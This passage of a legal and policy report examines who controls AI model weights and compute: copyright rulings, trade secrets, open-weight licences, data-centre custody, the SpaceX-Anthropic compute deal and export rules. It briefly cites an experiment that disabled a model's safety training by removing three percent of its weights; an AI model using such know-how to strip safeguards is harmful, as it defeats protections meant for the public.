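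In England, Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty couldn't prove that the model was trained in the UK, so it was left with a claim that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), Getty had to show that somebody had imported or dealt in the model, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe this. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible can be an article, which Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Copyright and AI* describes as the main point the case clarified. But she held that the weights were not a copy of Getty's pictures and did not store one. According to Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, she reasoned that using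 infringing copies to make something doesn't make the product an infringing copy.

In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal because she thought this was a question on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Getty was about to argue the appeal. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability imports the weights into Britain only when people there download them. The weights for the web version stay on foreign servers, so Stability could presumably continue to offer that version even if Getty won. Whether a British copyright owner had any claim over the file would then depend on where the machines were located.

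A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that OpenAI's models reproduced lyrics in response to simple prompts. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model", and that it didn't need to know exactly how the model had memorised them. OpenAI has appealed.

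The same court extended this reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. Suno argued that its weights were mathematical patterns and that GEMA had provoked the outputs. According to Conventus Law, the judges answered that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer a model, so a recognisable melody could only have come from the model itself. One such output for each song was enough evidence. EU law forbids unauthorised reproduction "in any form", and the court held that this includes fixing a work in probability values. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared this to MP3 files, which also discard part of the original. The court also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining didn't protect Suno, because it doesn't cover memorised works (Morrison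 Foerster, *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*).

The Suno ruling conflicts with Getty, but less directly than The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter, says. The English judge found that the image model before her stored none of the pictures, while the Munich judges saw outputs that matched the songs. An English court might decide differently about a model that reproduced lyrics on request. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these disputes.) One awkward consequence is that the same file could be a copy of one song but not of another,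 and could stop being a copy of the first if the developer trained it further.

Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the first Munich ruling stretches the idea of reproduction to cover something that training does incidentally. This is a fair complaint about intention, but copyright owners don't ordinarily have to prove that a copy was intentional. The better objection is that the remedy is disproportionate. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* lists the orders against Suno, which include orders to stop storing six works as parameters and to stop offering the model in Germany. Suno can't simply delete six songs from a file of weights as it could from a disk, and filtering the outputs would leave them stored, so it has to retrain the model, withdraw it or pay for a licence.

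The ruling gives GEMA a veto over Suno's model but no title to it. That veto is a strong bargaining position for an organisation whose claim concerned six songs. It isn't yet secure, because the judgment is not final and, as Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes, the OpenAI case is still before the Munich appeal court.

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for the whole Union, but may decline to do so in its first case on generative AI. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the Court in November to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, since nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on the Hungarian publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. His advice doesn't bind the Court.

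### Recovering stolen weights

If an employee copies a closed model's weights to a company disk and sells the disk, the developer can recover the disk like any other stolen object, but relies mainly on trade secret law for the file. An American court can forbid use of the weights and order their deletion. It can also award the developer's losses and any further profit the defendant made, or a reasonable royalty instead, and can add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary circumstances, it can have officers seize the disk before the thief knows about the lawsuit.

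How much of this the developer gets depends on who has the copy.

| Holder of the copy | What the developer can expect |
|---|---|
| The thief | All the remedies above, though a thief may have no money |
| A buyer who knew or should have known | The same, usually with more money to collect |
| A buyer with no reason to know | Nothing for use before the buyer learns of the theft; afterwards an order to stop or, exceptionally, a royalty |
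| A cloud company hosting the file unawares | No damages, but often removal once it learns of the theft |
| Someone who downloads the file after a mass leak | Usually nothing, because the secret has gone |

Copyright would considerably strengthen the developer's position in the last three rows. A copyright owner can send a hosting company a formal notice, and under US law a company that ignores the notice risks losing its own protection from liability. A developer with only a trade secret has no equivalent procedure and may need a court order.

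A developer may also struggle to enforce its rights against a thief abroad. In 2024 a US appeals court allowed Motorola to recover profits that Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had earned worldwide from stolen trade secrets, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. A US court may have no such basis for an award against a foreign company that steals weights and uses them only in its own country. Even if the developer wins, it can collect only where the defendant has assets that a court can reach, and meanwhile the defendant can keep running the model on its own chips.

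## Open-weight licences and what an owner keeps after release

A developer that publishes its weights gives up their secrecy and so loses trade secret protection, the legal protection that suits weights best. Most developers attach a licence to the file to keep something narrower, such as credit, payment from large users or protection from rivals. If the customs service in the timber example had downloaded an open-weight model, the developer might never have known, and the licence would have been its only connection to the officers.

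### What the licences require

In Hohfeld's terms, a licence gives the user a privilege to copy and run the file, usually on conditions. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that the analyst Stephen O'Grady surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found that 40 were not closed. Half of the 40 were "weights available", a category whose licences can restrict use, and none qualified as open source AI. The table compares six licences, from the most permissive to the most restrictive.

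| Licence | Main conditions | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the copyright notice and licence text with every copy | No clause |
| Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files | Patent rights end if the user brings a patent suit over the work |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | Keep the licence and notices | All rights end if the user sues, claiming that the material infringes a patent or copyright |
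| Kimi K2.5 (modified MIT) | As MIT, but very large commercial products must display the model's name | No clause |
| DeepSeek's own licence | Obey a list of banned uses and bind later users to it | Patent rights end if the user brings a patent suit over the model |
| Llama 3.2 | Obey a use policy; credit Llama; get separate permission above 700 million monthly users; no rights in the image-reading models for companies based in the EU | On breach, after which the user must delete its copies, or if the user sues Meta over intellectual property in the model |

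MIT and Apache 2.0 are software licences. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, designed OpenMDW for models and released version 1.1 in May 2026. It grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, so users needn't work out which right protects a model's weights. If none of them does, the user never needed permission, which causes no problem under a permissive licence but makes a restrictive one useless.

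OpenMDW's one aggressive feature is its termination clause. For example, a music publisher that used an OpenMDW model would lose the right to use it if the publisher sued over songs in the weights. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that some open-source developers may think this goes too far, because they have their own complaints about code in training data.

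Some developers use custom licences to try to keep more control over a model after release. DeepSeek wrote one for its earlier models, and ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licence texts, reproduces it. To try to bind later users, DeepSeek required anyone who distributes the model, or hosts it for others, to put the same use restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the next user.

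Some developers also forbid users to train competing models. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) collects examples. Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium prohibits using the model or its outputs to create or improve another foundational model. Meta had a similar rule for Llama 2 but dropped it with Llama 3.1, and instead required developers who build on Llama to begin their model's name with "Llama". TechTarget still lists the ban among Llama's terms, which suggests that custom licences are hard to keep up with.

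### Whether the terms bind anyone

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley argue that most of these restrictions may be unenforceable in the United States. They start from the premise that copyright probably doesn't protect weights. The developer may own copyright in the software it ships with the weights, but that software is simple and users can run the weights with other software.

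Open-source licences rely on copyright. The owner of copyrighted code permits copying on certain conditions, so anyone who breaks a condition is copying without permission and infringes. A US appeals court upheld this mechanism in *Jacobsen v Katzer* (2008). It works even against a stranger who never read the licence, since the stranger has no other right to copy. But if there is no copyright in the weights, the stranger doesn't need permission to copy them, and the developer can't stop the copying by withdrawing permission.

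The developer can fall back on contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Meta and Stability AI make people click to accept their terms before downloading from the official pages. Other people then upload the same models elsewhere, sometimes with the licence changed or missing, and somebody who downloads one of those copies has not agreed to the developer's terms. The developer can't easily object to the copying itself, because an open-weight licence allows people to share the model.

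Even a user who did agree may have a defence. Contracts are a matter of state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or pre-empts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Courts have applied this to material that copyright doesn't protect, because otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict what Congress had left free for everyone. In *ML Genius v Google* (2022), a website that transcribed song lyrics accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The site didn't own the lyrics, and the appeals court held that its contract claim was pre-empted because it was an attempt to control copying.

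In *X Corp. v Bright Data* (2024), a California judge went further and held that state claims can also fail because they obstruct the purposes of copyright law. He wrote that X, by suing a company that had scraped public posts, would "entrench its own private copyright system". Henderson and Lemley think a ban on training rival models would be the most likely to fail under this reasoning. A ban on impersonating people would be more likely to survive because it concerns the purpose of a use and protects an interest other than control of copying.

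The best reply is *ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996), in which another appeals court enforced a licence restricting commercial use of a database that copyright didn't protect. It reasoned that contract rights aren't equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only its parties while copyright binds everyone. Many US courts follow this decision. Pre-emption by the Copyright Act is also an American doctrine, so a developer suing under another country's contract law wouldn't face it.

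That is a good answer on pre-emption. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms may bind users who actually agreed to them, and that companies may obey doubtful terms to avoid a long lawsuit. But *ProCD* doesn't help an owner against people who never agreed, and because anyone can pass the file on, those people may soon outnumber the ones who did.

Henderson and Lemley mostly welcome this result, because they think companies shouldn't be able to create something like copyright by posting terms on a web page. They concede that it leaves developers with even fewer tools against misuse. A licence could forbid hate speech or disinformation that the US Constitution prevents the government from banning. They would still rather have legislatures decide which uses to prohibit, partly because companies have more to gain from enforcing bans on competition than bans on harm. Licence terms can also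 deter researchers who test safety measures in good faith. Llama 3.2's policy, for example, forbids users to remove safety measures and makes no exception for such researchers.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sought damages or an injunction under such terms, even against people who used open image models to make fake sexual pictures of real people. San Francisco's city attorney sued some of the websites responsible. The lack of suits by developers is only weak evidence that the terms are unenforceable. Henderson and Lemley note that a company that trains on scraped web pages has another reason not to sue, since winning would help every website whose terms forbid scraping.

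### Composer 2 and Rakuten AI 3.0

Two cases in March 2026 raised the question of what a company owes when it builds on someone else's open weights. In one, Cursor, an American company that sells an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model from China's Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a debugging server and reading the model's identifier.

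Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the base model is Kimi K2.5 and describes two further stages of training, the second of which updated all the model's parameters. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that a Cursor vice-president said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing.

Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* puts Cursor's revenue at about $167 million a month and says Moonshot employees alleged a violation in posts they later deleted. On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

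An owner can give one user different terms from those it offers the public. If the partnership excused Cursor from displaying the name, Cursor broke no promise. Neither company has published the partnership's terms, so the clause remains untested. Moonshot got public credit because a user found the identifier and others pressed Cursor to explain it.

The facts about Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, are less certain. On 17 March Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0, a model of about 700 billion parameters whose training the Japanese government had partly funded. Rakuten released it under Apache 2.0 and credited "the best from the open source community" without naming DeepSeek. The model card doesn't name DeepSeek either, but it lists 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, the same figures as DeepSeek V3.

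Two small technology sites, KOCPC and Coinlive, report that Rakuten's configuration file contained the label "deepseek_v3". The label identifies only the model's design, so Rakuten could have trained new weights for it, but this is unlikely because a company that had trained so large a model from scratch would surely have advertised it. KOCPC also accuses Rakuten of deleting DeepSeek's MIT licence and adding a notice file, but no better source supports this.

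Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* calls the deletion a direct violation of the MIT licence. Whether that is right depends on which version of V3 Rakuten used. DeepSeek released the original's code under MIT but its weights under DeepSeek's own licence, as an open-source forum contributor pointed out in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek released an improved version under MIT in March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025). If Rakuten started from the improved version, it had to do little more than keep DeepSeek's notice. If it started from the original, it also had to pass on DeepSeek's use restrictions, which Apache 2.0 does not contain.

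On Henderson and Lemley's view, DeepSeek would struggle to win either claim in an American court, because it would need a copyright in the weights or proof that Rakuten had agreed to a contract. A Japanese court might decide differently. DeepSeek would have an even weaker claim against someone who now downloads Rakuten's model, because the only licence on the page is Rakuten's. A restriction that DeepSeek meant to bind every later user may have stopped doing so at the first re-release.

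### What still works after the download

A developer can't recall or correct published weights, or cut off their users. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that open-weight developers therefore could not have met the safety certifications in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Safeguards built into the weights are a weak substitute for this control. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which researchers disabled a model's safety training by removing three percent of its weights.

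Some licences give the developer powers it has no means of using. The 2022 licence for Stable Diffusion reserved a right to restrict use of the model remotely, although the model file contains nothing that would let the developer do so. Meta can terminate a Llama licence and demand deletion, but it has to trust the user to comply. California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but revocation does not disable a copy the licensee has already downloaded.

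The developer also can't monitor use. Outsiders identified the base model in both 2026 cases only because Cursor had left an identifier in its traffic and Rakuten had published its files. A company that ran a modified model privately would leave no such clues. Whoever hosts a copy can still log requests and shut that copy down, but after release the host may be someone other than the developer.

A developer can still sue to enforce its licence after release. A suit is most worthwhile against a company that has money and clicked to accept the terms, and least worthwhile against an anonymous user who got a copy from another site. The developer also keeps its trademark, which doesn't depend on any right in the weights. OpenMDW grants no trademark rights, so a developer that uses it can still object when someone sells an altered model under the original name.

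Pressure on hosting platforms works for a while. Meta sent notices over the leaked LLaMA weights but eventually gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the notices. Platforms that only store files are easy to replace, and Rakuten's model page already has a duplicate under another Hugging Face account. Companies that run models for customers are harder to replace. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most of its users need a company like Fireworks to run it. Moonshot, which developed the model, has some influence over such companies whether or not a court would enforce the licence, because they have businesses to protect and may want early access to the next model.

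A developer can withhold its next model without going to court, either by keeping it closed or by offering it only to customers who sign a contract. It can encourage them to sign by promising to cover legal claims over the model's output. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, warns that users who run open-weight models themselves may lack this protection. Competition limits how much pressure a developer can apply by withholding a model. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average, so a user refused one developer's new model may not wait long for another's. A customs service that is satisfied with how its old copy inspects timber can also ignore the new version indefinitely.

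## Physical custody of servers and data centres

A customs service satisfied with its old copy of a model still needs someone to keep the machines running. In the timber example, that is the landlord, who can stop the inspections by switching off the power. Whether a custodian can do more depends partly on the law, but mostly on what it has besides the machines.

### Possession, custody and bailment

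Under the common law, a person possesses a thing by physically controlling it and intending to keep others out. Lawyers sometimes say that a person who holds a thing under someone else's orders has only "custody" of it. A technician who carries a chip across the hall has custody in this sense, while the employer keeps possession. Physical custody concerns who can touch the machine, and it covers both the technician and the employer.

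In a bailment, one party (the bailee) holds another's goods and must return them or deal with them as agreed. A bailee, such as a warehouse or dry cleaner, must take reasonable care of the goods and can sue third parties who wrongfully take or damage them. In *The Winkfield* (1902), the English Court of Appeal let the Postmaster General recover the full value of mail lost in a collision at sea, although he didn't own it. A data centre that holds a customer's servers as a bailee could likewise sue a contractor who flooded them.

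A data centre is a bailee only if it takes possession of a customer's goods. In *Ashby v Tolhurst* (1937), the Court of Appeal held that a car park had not taken possession of a car, because the driver had only bought permission to leave it there. A company that keeps its own servers in a locked cage in someone else's data centre may be in the same position as the driver. A company that rents the data centre's own chips has handed over only data, which English courts have held cannot be possessed, so it has a contract but no goods to demand back.

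### What a holder can do alone

Cutting the power stops a model immediately, though the weights survive on disk. Unplugging the network also cuts users off immediately, but the model keeps running without receiving requests. Barring the owner's staff from the building takes longer to have an effect, because the model keeps working until something breaks.

A custodian can also refuse to return the machines or can move them, but moving them is hard. An Nvidia GB200 rack has 72 chips, weighs about 1.4 tonnes, and needs liquid cooling and roughly 120 kilowatts, so anyone who takes it needs another data centre. A model's weights are much easier to move. A trillion weights at one byte each fit on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive, although encryption can make the copy useless to whoever takes it.

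A custodian that wants to run a model on seized servers needs passwords and decryption keys, compatible serving software, and engineers who know how to operate the model and software. It also needs spare parts. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and attributed some 78 percent to confirmed or suspected hardware faults (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). A custodian that loses its suppliers can run a cluster for a while, but will have fewer working chips each month.

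Even an undisputed owner with its own engineers can fail to make good use of its chips. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which has absorbed his AI company xAI, had trouble using its Colossus 1 data centre for its own model, Grok. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, attributes this to mismatched chips and delays in the links to SpaceX's other data centres. Training requires thousands of chips to work in step, so slow ones hold up the rest. Tom's Hardware points out that chips don't need to be so tightly synchronised to answer users' requests with a finished model. Colossus 1 was therefore worth more to Anthropic, a competitor with more customers than it could serve, than to SpaceX.

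### The Colossus 1 lease

In May 2026 that competitor, Anthropic, announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee: more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX owns and houses the chips, and Anthropic runs its own models on them.

Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed the terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share offering. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, for capacity at Colossus 1 and its larger successor, Colossus 2. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic kept ownership of its models and data. SpaceX noted that it could still reallocate the capacity to its own projects.

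Musk and most journalists call this arrangement a lease, but SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements" in its filing. The difference could matter in court. American commercial law defines a lease of goods as a transfer of the right to possess and use them, so a lessee whose lessor shuts it out can claim that it has lost possession. A service customer can ordinarily claim only breach of contract. A judge would look at the substance of the agreements before their title, but SpaceX did not file the agreements themselves.

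Musk also described the deal in posts on X, and his account differs from what the companies filed.

| Subject | What the companies filed or announced | What Musk posted |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Monthly payments through May 2029 | "180 day lease"; no commitment for years |
| Ending the deal | In June's final prospectus, 90 days' notice after the first three months | 90 days' notice from either side after the 180 days |
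| SpaceX's own needs | SpaceX may reallocate the capacity | SpaceX "might need it back" but would offer a reasonable way out |
| Harm by Claude | Not in the announcement | SpaceX reserves the "right to reclaim the compute" if the AI harms humanity |

The first two rows conflict less than they seem to. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk may have been giving the earliest date either side could leave the deal. But his words, which Gizmodo quotes, more naturally mean 180 days plus the notice period, and The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* interpreted them that way.

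The clause in the last row is more serious, but Roytburg (2026) found it unclear whether the contract included any such clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed it. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Musk controls SpaceX through shares with ten votes each, so few people could overrule him.

But SpaceX can already leave on 90 days' notice without a reason. A right to reclaim the chips for harm to humanity would help SpaceX only if it wanted them back sooner, or during a period when neither side may give notice, and those periods have grown. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings, sets out the terms Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month after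 full delivery of the capacity, expected in December. Neither side could give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so the earliest exits are in spring 2027.

Musk's post is the only source for a claimed right to take the chips back early, and no filing supports it. SpaceX could still cut the power at any time. If it had no right to do so, it would owe damages, but Anthropic's customers would face disrupted service while lawyers settled the amount.

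SpaceX can decide whether Claude runs in Memphis, but nothing in the published terms lets it choose Claude's tasks or change its answers. Anthropic also buys capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has built software that moves work between their different chips, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, therefore overstated the owner's power when he told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now".

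Losing SpaceX's chips would still hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from Anthropic's filing that the company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion for short-term capacity. SpaceX received almost exactly $5.0 billion from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, about half of Anthropic's spending on computing went to SpaceX, though SpaceX supplied a smaller share of the capacity because short-term chips cost more. Anthropic has also signed $213.8 billion of agreements that depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or can be terminated, and it expects to pay nearly all of this after September 2027. SpaceX could give notice months before most of that capacity arrives.

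SpaceX also depended on Customer B, which provided 34.5 percent of its revenue that quarter. SpaceX had told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for the chips. It had a reason to say so, because it was explaining why its business didn't depend on the contract enough to require filing it. But chips were scarce at the time, and a custodian with other customers waiting depends less on any one of them.

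Anthropic plans to free itself from landlords that sell competing models through a programme of dedicated data centres called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that outside partners will find the sites and power and manage the buildings, and that Anthropic will lease the chips from them for five years. Anthropic's own staff would not have physical custody, because the partners would still run the buildings.

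### The state as a second custodian

Every data centre stands on some state's territory, and the police can enter it whether or not the operator agrees. The government therefore has latent custody of the servers inside, even if it has never handled them. SpaceX faced a milder form of this power in July 2026, when a lawsuit asked a court to shut down the gas turbines that supply Colossus 2 on the ground that SpaceX was running them without permits, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*. It may be easier to stop a model by challenging its power supply than by challenging its contract.

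A data centre may be operated by a foreign company, whose home government can give orders to the company's managers. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often this happens. They searched public sources for 193 countries and found 775 non-US data centre projects in 123 of them, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. For each project they recorded who ran the facility or provided its cloud services, and used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

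| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The relatively few of these projects that American companies run are the expensive ones. Richardson and colleagues combine this with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's capacity is on American soil. If the US also has legal authority over 48 percent of the remainder, it could claim jurisdiction over 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 percent of the total. The same calculation gives 80 percent for AI data centres.

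These figures are uncertain. The researchers could not identify an operator for over a third of the investment, and they stopped collecting data in 2024. They warn that 76 percent could be too high because China publishes so little. The 54 percent comes from a count of "hyperscale" data centres, the very large kind that American cloud companies favour, so the calculation combines figures for different sets of data centres. The finding that American operators predominate is more reliable, since they account for about three-quarters of the investment with an identified operator.

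Richardson and colleagues also warn that a government with jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control it. Control depends on whether the government can enforce its orders, whether the company cooperates, and what other governments have agreed to. Suppose the US orders an American operator to cut off a customer in a data centre in the Gulf, and the host government orders it to continue the service. The operator's head office may be able to disconnect the machines remotely within minutes. The host can send police to the building, but they can't log in to the machines. The US can therefore stop the work much more easily than it can keep it going against the host's wishes. The host is in nearly the opposite position if it can find engineers to help.

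### The obsolescing bargain

A host government may also gain power by waiting. The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his book about multinational companies. A government that wants a copper mine must first attract a company that could dig elsewhere. Nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable, so the government offers low taxes and a long concession. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it, most of the risk is gone, and local officials have learned the business. The government can now demand higher taxes or a share of the ownership, and the company will usually agree if leaving would cost it more. In extreme cases, the government expropriates the mine.

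Data centres resemble mines in that the company pays before it earns anything and can't easily move what it has built. But chips lose their value much faster than copper in the ground. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre abroad, $7 billion of it on chips that last five years and $3 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 25. If both lose value evenly, the site is worth about $8.5 billion after one year and $3.9 billion after four. The host country can therefore threaten to seize less each year unless the company buys new chips, and if the host doubles the company's taxes, the company may put the next ones somewhere else.

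Research on factories supports this. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries*, found that bargaining power inevitably passed to the host country in mining and oil, but not in manufacturing. Companies whose technology kept changing still had something the host wanted. AI hosts are unusually dependent on future supplies. Richardson and colleagues found at least some American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify, so a host that seized a data centre would risk losing the operator and access to American spare parts and newer chips.

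The ageing of chips protects an investor less against seizure in two situations. The first is a shortage, when older chips are still in demand. SpaceX's predecessor built Colossus 1 in 2024, and Anthropic still wanted to use it two years later. The second is when a government wants the machines only once, for a war or an election, and doesn't mind if no company invests there again. Such a government has a reason to act early, while the chips are new. A host that plans to tax data centres for thirty years has more to lose from a reputation for seizing them, and its land and grid connection remain an advantage after the chips wear out.

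### Using chips without holding them

Some Chinese laboratories use American-designed chips that they neither own nor have custody of. US export rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but for years a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a data centre there, and the engineers planned to train a model on them and take it home.

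A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government can enforce the rule by pressing the operators who hold the chips, without having to find or seize anything in China. Operators have good reason to comply if they want to buy more chips. A Chinese laboratory that rents computing power from them doesn't hold the chips and has, at best, a contract with an operator whose government or supplier has told it to stop. Enforcement is harder if the laboratory rents through a company registered elsewhere, because the operator may not know who its customer is.

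The rule also comes too late for models that already exist. A laboratory that rents chips for training can download the weights and keep running them on whatever chips it has at home after the rental ends, but it loses the means to train the next model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.5, would expect the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas chips.

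## Four disputes between an owner and a holder

A laboratory that loses its rented chips can keep the weights it has downloaded, but a company that leases out an aircraft has no second copy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines kept hundreds of aircraft that belonged to Western leasing companies, and Western governments froze about €300 billion that belonged to Russia's central bank. In 1951 Iran took over a British refinery at Abadan, and in 1956 Egypt took over the Suez Canal. In all four disputes, the owner had a respectable legal claim but someone else held the property. Proving title didn't get the property back in any of these cases, though title was usually still worth something.

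### The aircraft in Russia

In April 2022 Russian airlines flew 1,160 passenger aircraft, about 700 of them leased from foreign companies. Foreign-made aircraft carried about 95 percent of passenger traffic. These figures come from a Russian government plan quoted in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), the London High Court judgment on the leasing companies' insurance claims.

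The EU banned the supply of aircraft to Russia from 26 February and gave lessors until 28 March to end existing leases. AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, immediately asked its Russian customers to fly its aircraft to France, Spain or Ireland, and by 10 March it had terminated all their leases. McGuireWoods, a law firm that acted for another lessor, says the lessors were entitled to immediate possession once the airlines defaulted.

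The Russian government stopped the returns in stages. On 5 March its aviation agency "recommended" that airlines stop flying leased aircraft abroad, where lessors might have them impounded. On 10 March the government banned the export of aircraft. On 12 March Bermuda, where many of the aircraft were registered, suspended their certificates of airworthiness, and on 14 March Russia passed a law allowing it to issue its own certificates. Further rules let airlines put the aircraft on the Russian register without the lessor's consent or proof that the original registry had released them, although the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, forbids dual registration.

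Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told legislators on 22 March that the government had moved almost 800 aircraft to the Russian register. He said the West would impound any that went there for servicing because "we took someone else's property". By June he was denying that Russia had expropriated anything, since the airlines were still paying rent in roubles into restricted accounts.

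Some of the airlines didn't want to keep the aircraft. AirBridgeCargo, a freight company, was paying to store aircraft it couldn't use and applied to return its whole fleet, but the government refused to let it return those owned by AerCap and another lessor, Dubai Aerospace Enterprise (DAE). Azur Air, a charter airline, promised to disconnect some circuits on an AerCap jet and report a technical fault so that AerCap could have the jet arrested in Egypt, and then flew it there. The airlines had custody, but the state could keep the aircraft in the country by vetoing their export. An AI developer could be in AerCap's position if a foreign cloud company were willing to return the developer's servers but the local government forbade it.

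Russia's veto was much weaker abroad. Savelyev said Russia lost 78 aircraft in other countries. Even there, lessors usually needed the airline's help, and AerCap recovered only one aircraft without it. When AerCap obtained an order to arrest an Aeroflot jet in Sri Lanka in June 2022, Russia threatened to withdraw a facility for oil and gas exports, and the authorities released the jet four days later.

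### Flying without approved parts

Airliners need a steady supply of certified parts, software updates and maintenance manuals to stay safe, and the sanctions cut off all three. Airlines took parts from some aircraft to keep others flying and bought more through intermediaries in countries that had not joined the sanctions. Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023. In 2022 the government planned to keep at least 70 percent of the foreign fleet flying until the end of 2025, while Russian factories built replacements. Putin sounded less confident that September, when he publicly asked whether the aircraft would last one year, two or three.

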